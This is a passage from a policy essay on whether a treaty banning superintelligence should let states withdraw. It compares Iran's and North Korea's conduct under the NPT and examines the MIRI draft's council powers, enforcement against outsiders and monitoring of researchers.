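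On 28 March, a month into the war, a member of Iran's parliament introduced a bill to leave the NPT. According to Flatoff, the bill also aimed to repeal the law that put the 2015 agreement into effect and to support new nuclear agreements with friendly countries. Supporters asked parliament to use its fastest procedure. But parliament was not meeting in person because of the strikes, and the Guardian Council, which reviews Iranian laws, could have vetoed the bill.

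Supporters of withdrawal complained that the treaty had not protected Iran. In the Tehran Times article *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*, the spokesman of parliament's national security committee said membership had neither prevented attacks by nuclear powers nor brought Iran any benefit. He also asked why the West should object when the United States had left more than 60 international bodies and agreements.

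Iran's government behaved more cautiously. It submitted five working papers to the NPT's review conference, which began in New York on 27 April, and Flatoff takes this as a sign that it still planned to take part.

### The agency's referral and parliament's answer

The next serious push came after the agency reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, for the first time in 20 years. The board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, according to ABC News. Russia, China and Niger voted against. In response to a similar report in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and then imposed sanctions. This time the Council was unlikely to act, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), because Russia and China opposed the referral and both have a veto.

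Iran's ambassador told the board that the strikes had made safe access to the bombed sites materially impossible. Two weeks later, President Masoud Pezeshkian said Iran would accept verification, but only as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. Iran was thus bargaining over inspections that the NPT already required.

On 20 September another lawmaker submitted a second urgent withdrawal bill, which needed the Speaker's approval before parliament could debate it, according to Al-Ahed News' *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal*. Tehran Times' *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT* reports that 130 lawmakers signed a statement the same month asking parliament to begin leaving the treaty. The lawmakers cited attacks on facilities under international inspection, the killing of nuclear scientists and the loss of benefits that the treaty promises. They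 also accused inspectors of spying and said that accepting the fullest supervision had become a tool for "identifying and targeting" Iran's strengths.

Iran's legal case for withdrawal is better than North Korea's was in 1993, because the bombing of inspected nuclear plants fits the wording of Article X much more naturally than a military exercise in a neighbouring country does.

The accusation of spying is harder to assess. The attackers didn't need the agency to tell them where the main plants were, since Natanz and Fordow had been public knowledge for well over a decade, but a list of sites and equipment would help anyone planning an attack. Members of an AI ban would have to hand over a similar list of chips and data centres, and after Iran's experience some would worry about who else might see it.

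### Where Iran stood in early December 2026

On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses Iran's supreme leader, called on the authorities to discuss leaving the NPT, according to Fakti.bg's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*. Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said Iran might leave if military action against it resumed, as Sputnik's *伊朗外交部：伊朗目前仍是《不扩散核武器条约》缔约国，尚未决定退出* (2026) reported.

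On 23 November Ebrahim Azizi, chairman of the Iranian parliament's national security committee, said parliament was ready to pass an urgent withdrawal law as soon as the country's leadership decided to leave the treaty (Kommersant's *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО*). The same day the foreign ministry's spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said the ministry had received no such decision. He added that Iran was still a member and was fulfilling its obligations (TASS's *Iran has yet to communicate its decision regarding NPT membership to MFA*), a claim that the agency's board had rejected in September.

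Both statements fit a policy in which the leadership controls the decision and parliament keeps the threat visible. By late November parliament was passing other laws, so practical obstacles no longer explain the delay. *Iranian parliament passes bill allowing non-clerics to serve as intelligence minister*, in The Times of Israel, reports one example. By 3 December Iran had apparently neither voted to withdraw nor given notice.

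The war was still unresolved. The blockade continued, and President Trump had put off a decision on further action until January, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Delays Iran Decision to January, Says 'Don't Feel Sorry'*. According to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026), the US midterm elections in November had made a new full-scale attack less likely for the time being. Rezaei's condition for leaving the treaty could still be met within weeks.

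### Why Iran has threatened to leave but stayed

Analysts who spoke to DW in August thought Iran gained more from threatening to leave than it would from leaving. Behrooz Bayat, a former consultant to the International Atomic Energy Agency, said other governments would almost certainly see a withdrawal as a sign that Iran wanted at least the option of building a bomb. That could bring more economic pressure and more attacks, and complicate Russia's work at Bushehr. Russia does not want Iran to leave, according to Kommersant.

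Shahin Modarres, a security analyst in Rome, said Iran benefits from ambiguity. By staying in the treaty while limiting inspections, Iran can keep its rivals guessing about what it has and what it intends. Announcing a withdrawal would turn a dispute about compliance into an open declaration of intent.

The three-month notice period adds to the danger for Iran. During that time, Israel and the United States would know that Iran was leaving, but Iran would still be bound by the treaty. A hostile government could treat the last day of the notice period as its deadline for an attack.

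Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, who sits on the same parliamentary committee, takes this reasoning further. In Vetogate's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026), he says that Iran will not leave the treaty, on instructions from higher officials. He thinks it should withdraw only once it has a nuclear weapon, because merely announcing or debating a withdrawal could do it further harm. He is one lawmaker, and Iran's government still says that it does not want nuclear weapons. But the timing calculations for an AI ban suggested the same strategy of finishing first and giving notice afterwards.

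Iran has so far gained much less from threatening to leave the treaty than North Korea gained from giving notice. North Korea's notice led to direct talks, fuel oil and a promise of two reactors. Iran has been referred to the Security Council and remains under blockade. This is most likely because the United States feared war in Korea more than making concessions, whereas by 2026 it was already fighting Iran.

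### Comparing the two cases

Nobody attacked North Korea after it left the treaty, while two countries bombed Iran, which had stayed in. Too much else differed between the two cases to conclude that a state is safer outside a treaty than inside it, though a government might still draw that conclusion.

| | North Korea, June 1994 | North Korea, January 2003 | Iran, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the NPT | Member, with its notice suspended | Announced that it was leaving | Member |
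| Had the agency's board found a breach? | Yes | Yes | Yes, a day before the attack |
| State of the programme | Perhaps enough plutonium for one or two bombs | Perhaps one or two bombs | No known bomb, but a large stock of 60 per cent uranium |
| Main US ally nearby | South Korea, against a strike | South Korea, against a strike | Israel, which attacked first |
| Result | The US planned a strike but did not carry it out | No attack | Israel and the US attacked |

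Comparing North Korea in 1994 and 2003 gives better evidence than comparing it with Iran, because its neighbours and artillery were much the same in both years. The risk of an American attack seems to have been lower in 2003, when North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty, than in 1994, when it was still formally a member and the United States came closest to attacking. The comparison is still imperfect, because by 2003 North Korea's suspected bombs had become a greater worry and the United States was about to fight in Iraq.

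The threat of retaliation probably explains better than treaty membership why Iran was attacked and North Korea was not. Commanders expected a war in Korea to cause hundreds of thousands of casualties within three months. Iran could retaliate too, and it fired missiles at Israel in 2025 and struck American targets in Jordan in September 2026, after the United States had destroyed five of its oil tankers. The attackers evidently considered this level of retaliation acceptable, but they could not have accepted the destruction of Seoul.

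Allies affected the outcome in both cases. China was bound by treaty to defend North Korea, while Iran's partners, Russia and China, supported it with votes and statements but did not fight for it. Among America's allies, South Korea urged restraint because it would have suffered most from a war, while Israel thought an Iranian bomb would be worse than a war and struck first.

The stage each programme had reached is harder to interpret. North Korea's plants at Yongbyon stood together above ground, so they would have been easier to bomb than Iran's Fordow plant, which is under a mountain. But a strike there could not have destroyed bombs or plutonium hidden elsewhere, so by 2003 North Korea may have been too far advanced to disarm by bombing. Iran in 2025 was close enough to a bomb to alarm its enemies but did not yet have one to deter them. That would make the period just before completion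 the most dangerous for a state that breaks or leaves a ban.

There are also very few cases. If other governments attacked 95 per cent of the states that left a treaty like the NPT, one in twenty would still escape, and North Korea could be that one. Counting Israel's strikes on reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, three countries have been attacked while they were members. But nearly every country is a member, and the few outside the treaty, apart from South Sudan, have nuclear weapons or are widely believed to have them. Those nuclear states may be safe because of their weapons rather than their legal status.

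North Korea was not attacked for leaving the treaty, which suggests that lawful withdrawal from an AI ban would not necessarily lead to war. Iran was attacked while it was still a member, which suggests that including a right to withdraw would not necessarily keep a ban free of force.

### Did the attacks make withdrawal more likely?

The June 2025 strikes gave Iranians who wanted to leave the NPT a stronger argument. They could already complain that the treaty was unfair, and now they could add that it had failed to keep Iran's inspected plants safe. Both the March and September bills relied on that complaint.

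That doesn't show that the strikes will make Iran leave. DW notes that Iranian politicians had raised the idea before the bombing, in earlier disputes with the West. After nearly 18 months, two wars and two bills, Iran has still not given notice of withdrawal. Fear of another attack may be one reason it has stayed. The strikes could have made Iran's leaders more willing to leave but also more afraid to announce it.

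Supporters of force can make the stronger claim that the strikes on Iran worked and American restraint toward North Korea failed. North Korea was not attacked and now has about 50 warheads, while Iran was attacked and has no known bomb.

It is too early to tell whether the strikes on Iran prevented a bomb or persuaded Iran's leaders that they need one. Iran hasn't tested a bomb, but neither had North Korea eighteen months after it left the treaty, and its first test came more than two years after that. Iran's uranium is unaccounted for, and the inspectors who might notice a secret attempt to use it cannot visit the bombed sites. The strikes probably delayed any Iranian bomb, but they killed a great many people.

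In March 2011, as Western aircraft bombed Libya, North Korea's foreign ministry said that Libya had been tricked into giving up its weapons programme in 2003 so that it could be invaded. The claim was unfair, because the bombing was a response to Libya's civil war, but a nervous government could easily believe it. Conditional exit from an AI ban would require a state to trust others in the same way, because it would have to surrender its chips to countries that might attack it later.

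### Notice periods and the fear of attack

Under an AI ban, as with conditional exit, force would be a convincing threat mainly against medium-sized countries without nuclear weapons, whose position would be closer to Iran's than to North Korea's. But governments that believed superintelligence could kill everyone would accept heavier losses to prevent it than Clinton would accept to keep North Korea from building a handful of bombs. North Korea's case may therefore understate how likely force would be under an AI ban.

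Iran's reluctance to give notice also shows a drawback of long notice periods. The twelve months' notice in the MIRI draft would give the other members more time to respond, but it would also give a departing state's enemies twelve months to bomb it. A government that expected an attack would therefore have good reason to stay in the treaty, restrict inspections and carry on banned work in secret instead of giving notice.

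Members could reduce that temptation by promising not to attack a state during its notice period, as long as inspectors had full access and its chips were leaving the country on schedule. Iran's experience suggests that governments would find such a promise hard to believe. When Israel attacked in June 2025, inspectors were still working in Iran, and American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet two days later.

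## How the rule on withdrawal changes the authority's use of force over time

The dilemma's fourth premise is that an authority with a standing power to use force tends, over time, to use it against more targets, on weaker evidence and by more means. The rule on withdrawal affects all three, because it determines whom the authority has to confront and how much it can find out about them first.

### Open exit: demands for more power after each departure

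If members may leave freely, the authority has little reason to use force at first, and a government that dislikes its conduct can leave. But the Iranian case suggests that a notice of withdrawal can itself prompt a strike, because rivals would want to act while inspectors still knew where the chips were.

In the longer run, the reaction of the remaining members matters more, because once one state had left and started building, they would want stronger powers to stop the next one. The UN's measures against North Korea grew in this way after it left the NPT. In 2006 the Security Council called on governments to inspect cargo going to and from North Korea. In March 2016 it required them to inspect all such cargo on their territory. In December 2017 it required them to seize suspect ships in their ports and to send home North Korean workers, including building labourers, within two years.

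But the Council never authorized military force, it aimed the measures at a single country, and Russia later used its veto to end the monitoring panel. The case therefore supports only a mild form of the fourth premise.

If states could leave the ban freely, the authority's powers would probably grow in jumps after each departure. They might hardly grow at all if no capable state left.

### No exit: objectors become offenders

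When a treaty forbids withdrawal, a government that has lost a dispute with the authority can only submit or break the rules. Every serious objection then reaches the authority as a violation. A state that shut out inspectors because they had abused their powers would look much like a state that was hiding a training run.

The authority would also have reason to act earlier. If leaving is an offence, preparing to leave becomes suspicious, and preparation is much harder to define than leaving itself. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues permits withdrawal, but before approving any transfer of chipmaking equipment to a member, the governing council would already have to assess the risk that the member will withdraw. Without a lawful exit, officials might extend such assessments to stockpiles of ordinary chips, or to an opposition party that promised to withdraw its country.

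The Soviet Union widened its grounds for using force against members of the Warsaw Pact, its military alliance with its satellites. The treaty of 1955 gave members no way out for 20 years. On 1 November 1956 the Hungarian prime minister, Imre Nagy, announced that his country was leaving, and Soviet tanks attacked Budapest three days later. In 1968 Czechoslovakia's leaders promised to stay in the pact, but the Soviet Union and several allies invaded anyway because they objected to the country's political reforms, which might one day have led it to leave.

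The Warsaw Pact is weak evidence about a treaty with a narrow purpose. Soviet leaders decided to crush the Hungarian revolt the day before Nagy announced that Hungary would leave the pact, and they would probably have invaded both Hungary and Czechoslovakia whatever the treaty said. Albania left the pact in 1968 and nobody attacked it.

Forbidding withdrawal could also reduce the use of force, because every state that joined would remain open to inspection, and inspectors can clear up many suspicions that would otherwise lead to threats. Better inspection does not necessarily require more coercion. After the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency drew up a stronger inspection agreement that each country was free to accept or reject.

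### Conditional exit: watching former members without end

Under a conditional exit, the authority first has to disarm the departing state and then make sure it stays disarmed for as long as it remains outside the ban. The number of countries it has to keep disarmed grows with each departure and falls only when one rejoins. The draft encourages members to help detect dangerous AI work in non-parties, but former members would have no seat at review conferences and no way to contest what the intelligence agencies reported about them.

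The draft's definitions could also make a former member a target of force even if it didn't change its behaviour. Under Article II, any AI development that exceeds the training limits without the Technical Body's authorization "shall be assumed" to aim at superintelligence, and Article XII allows force against activities with that aim. For example, a country could leave and train a model with 5 × 10²³ operations, half the present limit. If the limit later fell to 10²³, other states could treat the country's next model trained with the same number of operations as an attempt to build superintelligence.

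Evidence about countries that have left the ban would usually be poor, but governments might act on it anyway. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a strike does 10 units of harm whether or not the target is guilty, while failing to stop a real superintelligence project does 1,000. Striking then looks worthwhile whenever the chance that the project is real exceeds 1 per cent. At that threshold, 99 out of every 100 strikes would hit a site where nobody was building superintelligence. Inspectors could often settle the question peacefully in a member state, but a former member has no duty to admit them.

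Drafters could choose milder ways to deal with outsiders. A moratorium proposal in the magazine Persuasion suggests that members of the moratorium could respond with export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation. Relying on these alone would slow the drift toward coercion, but would also give a determined outsider with its own chips a better chance of finishing the banned AI.

Forbidding withdrawal probably pushes an authority furthest toward coercion, because it makes leaving an offence and takes away the members' last form of protest. Allowing withdrawal only on certain conditions comes close if hardly any government could meet them. Allowing members to leave freely creates the least pressure toward coercion until a capable state leaves. The ranking could then reverse, since frightened members might forbid withdrawal and adopt every power they had previously refused.

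### Who would hold power under the MIRI draft

Under the MIRI draft, the governments on the Executive Council make almost all the important decisions. MIRI says the council would consist "initially and perhaps ultimately" of the United States and China. The council appoints the Director-General, who runs the Technical Body for a four-year term, and can dismiss the Director-General at any time. It may invite other members to its discussions, but they cannot vote.

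The council can also amend the treaty. Under Article XIV, an amendment takes effect for all members as soon as the council's members agree on it. Other members may recommend amendments, which the council can ignore, and may attend a review conference every three years. The usual rule, under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, is that an amendment binds only the members that have accepted it, unless the treaty provides otherwise.

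If the United States and China agreed, they could widen Article XII to allow force against a country that sheltered banned researchers. A third country that had joined under narrower terms would have to accept the change or leave, and leaving would mean losing all its large chip clusters.

If delay would be dangerous, the Director-General can also use emergency powers to immediately change the training limits, the size of cluster that needs monitoring and the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it, so either the United States or China can stop it from becoming permanent. But nothing in the text prevents the Director-General from issuing the same change again, and 30 days is long enough for a member to attack a project that was within the limits before the change.

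Scher and colleagues argue that the treaty will be easier to adapt if few governments have to agree. AI changes quickly, and a council of 40 might still be debating a new training method after someone has already used it. They also expect powerful states to bargain for seats.

Because both powers must agree to any change, neither can impose one alone, but third countries have no protection from changes that both want. The United States and China might both like to keep India from building a chip industry, for example, and the withdrawal-risk test would give them a respectable reason to refuse it the equipment. If either left before the council had grown, the text would apparently let the other govern the treaty alone.

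### Coercive for the weak and leaky for the strong

Force could keep most countries in the ban, but the members would risk nuclear war if they used it against the United States or China. Epoch AI estimates that these two countries together have more than four-fifths of the world's AI computing power.

The draft widens this gap. A challenge inspection, in which inspectors visit a suspected site at short notice, needs the approval of the whole council, so the United States or China could veto an inspection on its own soil. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. Even so, no member of the convention has ever requested a challenge inspection.

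The two powers could still monitor each other's declared data centres well. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve in person every training run above 10²² operations, and each country would gather its own intelligence. These arrangements might reveal a violation by either country, but the other would then have to decide how to respond.

When great powers have left arms treaties, their rivals have not used force. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 because it wanted to build missile defences, as Finke recounts. Russia responded the next day by declaring that it was no longer bound by another arms treaty. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, which has since expired. By contrast, Israel and the United States bombed Iran while it was still a member of the NPT.

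The same AI ban could thus be coercive for weak states and leaky for strong ones. This is a serious objection to the draft, because the authority would use most of its force on the countries least able to build superintelligence. The imbalance would also weaken one of the usual restraints on drift, since governments are more careful about the powers they create when they expect those powers to be used against them.

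MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) gives a different account of what would keep the great powers in the agreement. It compares the agreement to wartime alliances between rivals, such as the one between the Western democracies and the Soviet Union against Hitler. Shared fear keeps members in such an alliance, as threats do elsewhere. A coalition exists to defeat a danger, not just deter it, and MIRI argues that members would have to make it impossible for anyone, including superpowers, to build superintelligence unsafely.

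The comparison explains why two rivals might sign and suggests when they might stop cooperating. MIRI says that coalitions last only as long as the threat does. One of its examples is China's Nationalists and Communists, who suspended their civil war to fight Japan and resumed it after Japan's defeat. In an AI ban, the threat could end for one member before the other. If Chinese scientists convinced their government that they could control superintelligence, China would no longer share the fear that held the coalition together, and no American threat could safely replace that fear.

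### From force against states to control of people

Even frequent attacks on data centres would not by themselves produce stable totalitarianism. Israel destroyed Iraq's reactor in 1981 without gaining any say over how Iraqis lived. To last, a totalitarian regime has to keep governing what individuals may say and do. The MIRI draft comes closest to this in its rules on research.

Article VIII divides restricted research into work that researchers may do under supervision and work that is banned. Members must prevent people from carrying out, funding, teaching or publishing banned research. The Technical Body can redraw the boundary unless the council vetoes the change, and Scher and colleagues want the restrictions to be able to cover new approaches to AI, such as systems modelled on the brain.

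Article IX sets out how members could enforce these bans. Each country must have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in nearby fields and punishes violations severely enough to deter them. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors inside high-risk organizations. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

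The more people who could do the dangerous work, the more of society this would affect. Besides the 5,000 or so technical staff of the top AI companies, Scher and colleagues estimate that some 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and that millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. If officials interviewed everyone on their list once a year, and each did 200 interviews, they would need 25 interviewers for the company staff and 350 for the conference attendees. Ten million people would require 50,000 interviewers, more than half as many as the full-time staff of East Germany's secret police in 1989.

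The smaller of these systems would resemble existing controls on nuclear scientists. Since 1946, American law has treated information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. The United States has remained a democracy under this rule, which is good evidence that a narrow research ban need not lead to total control.

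But the same system has punished dissent. In 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission revoked Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance after charges that included his opposition to building the hydrogen bomb. He was not imprisoned, but he lost his influence on policy, and the government did not annul the decision until 2022. Under an AI ban, a researcher who argued that the limits were too strict might find it equally hard to show that scientific disagreement was not disloyalty. The draft lets researchers ask where the limits lie and request changes, but it gives them no right to appeal to an independent court.

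It does contain some protections. A researcher's own government may oversee the interviews, the authority has no police force of its own, and reports to the council must keep personal information confidential where possible. Members must also offer asylum to whistleblowers, but this helps only people who report violations. A scientist facing punishment under the ban could not find refuge in any member state, because every member would have to enforce the same ban. A country that had withdrawn might take the scientist in, which is one reason a state's right to withdraw also matters to individuals.

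Monitoring could also spread to the general public if AI models became more capable. Scher and colleagues focus on training because they judged in August 2025 that existing models could not do much to help build superintelligence. If developers trained a model that could, the authority would have to control how people used it, which Scher and colleagues say would require more invasive measures. Inspectors might need to see what users were asking their AI systems to do. Delaying a ban until models are more capable could therefore make the ban more intrusive from the start.

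Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse central control of AI hardware and the tracking of researchers, but they argue that the present course is far riskier because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. This is a strong reason to prefer the draft to an unrestrained race, and it is compatible with adding better safeguards to the draft. Scher and colleagues also recommend narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries.

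Using force against states does not automatically lead to controlling people. That step would become likely if small groups could make dangerous progress with ordinary computers, or if models already in public use became dangerous. In either case, governments would have to choose between mass surveillance and giving up the ban, whatever the treaty said about withdrawal.

### Substitutes for a unilateral right to leave

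Drafters could try to keep the benefits of exit without letting one state decide alone. For instance, they could give the treaty a fixed term, such as the five years Finke recommends. If the parties could not agree by then on how to relax the limits, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end.

The NPT began with a term of 25 years, after which Article X required a conference to decide, by a majority of the parties, whether to extend the treaty for a fixed period or indefinitely. This gave the non-nuclear states some leverage over the nuclear powers. At the conference in New York in May 1995, they agreed to an indefinite extension in return for stronger reviews, promises on disarmament and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons. No such zone exists 31 years later, and the non-nuclear states can no longer threaten to let the treaty lapse. Members of an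 AI ban who wanted lasting influence over its authority would do better to insist on repeated short extensions.

Under a treaty with a fixed term, leakage comes on the day the term ends, when every member becomes free to build at once. Finke points out that developers who expected the treaty to lapse could spend its last years preparing, and that companies would focus their lobbying on the renewal.

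Much depends on how many states must agree to a renewal. Suppose there are six capable states, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of voting against each renewal. If all six must agree, the ban has about a 74 per cent chance of surviving one vote (0.95⁶) and a 29 per cent chance of surviving four. If five votes are enough, its chance of surviving four rises to 88 per cent. The entire increase comes from cases in which the others outvote a capable state at least once, and they would then have to persuade that state to comply or force it to. A looser voting rule therefore makes the ban more likely to survive but leaves the authority with more people to coerce.

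Members could instead have a treaty with no end date that a large majority could dissolve. No government could gain a head start by leaving, because the limits would end for everyone together. Dissolution would be rare, but it would remove every limit. The outcome would also depend on who could vote. In a treaty with 190 members, a two-thirds majority would be 127 states, most of which would have no chance of building superintelligence. Drafters might therefore also require a majority of the states that could build it.

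A minority that cannot win enough votes to lift a ban may leave instead, as Japan did over commercial whaling. The International Whaling Commission adopted its ban in 1982 and can lift it only by a three-quarters majority. Japan tried for years to change the policy, and in September 2018 the members rejected its last major proposal by 41 votes to 27. Japan left the following summer and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. The voting rule bound Japan only while it was willing to remain a member.

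A third substitute would let a state leave only if independent reviewers accepted its reasons. The reviewers could distinguish a government that the authority had really abused from one that wanted to race ahead. The International Court of Justice reviewed a case of this kind after Hungary announced in May 1992 that it was ending a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia on building dams on the Danube, partly because of new knowledge about the environmental risks. In September 1997 the Court ruled that Hungary had no right to end the treaty, which was still in force, but Hungary has never built its dam.

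The case began in July 1993 and took more than four years. A well-equipped state that knew how to build superintelligence might need only months to do so, so an AI ban would need a panel that had to rule within weeks. Reviewers could also mistakenly allow a dangerous state to withdraw, and a refusal would bind only a government that respected it. The United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to obey the Court's Nicaragua judgment, and China rejected a 2016 arbitration ruling against its claims in the South China Sea. Outside review would therefore have the same asymmetry as force.

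A narrower right to withdraw might address the gradual widening of the council's powers more directly. In 1945 the founders of the UN recorded that a member did not have to stay if an amendment it had not accepted changed its rights and obligations. A similar rule in an AI ban would let states leave, after surrendering their large clusters, when the council widened its powers. The council would then have to consider how many members it might lose before allowing force on new grounds.

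This right to withdraw would give states too many chances to leave if ordinary technical changes triggered it, since the authority would have to tighten the training limits as methods improved. Drafters could confine the right to amendments that expanded the use of force or the monitoring of people. They could also let an objecting state stay in the ban under the old rules, which would usually be safer than letting it leave. The amendment would then be harder to enforce, but only against that state.

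### How outsiders could recognize drift

An authority that became more coercive would probably describe each step as a necessary response to new technology. Sometimes it would be right, because it would have to keep lowering its limits as methods improved. But limits that fell faster than measured progress would suggest that officials wanted more control than the danger required. Even limits that only kept pace would bring more people under supervision, so governments would also need to track how many people were supervised.

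The MIRI draft provides a starting point against which observers could measure other changes.

| What might widen | Rule in the MIRI draft | Evidence of drift |
|---|---|---|
| Targets of force | Projects aimed at superintelligence | Attacks on states accused only of keeping chips or sheltering researchers |
| Standard of proof | "Credible evidence" | More attacks on sites where investigators later find no banned project |
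| Means | Force as a last resort | Fewer attempts at sanctions or inspection before an attack |
| Emergency powers | Changes lapse after 30 days without council approval | The Director-General repeatedly reissues changes that have lapsed |
| Monitoring of people | Researchers in restricted or nearby fields | Officials add students, teachers or critics of the ban |

The present text would keep much of this evidence secret. A state that uses force must publish a statement, but the results of interviews and employment checks go to the council, whose members would run the monitoring. Drafters could require the authority to publish each year how many people it monitored, how many it penalized and how often it used its emergency powers. They could also let the other members appoint the auditors who check those figures.
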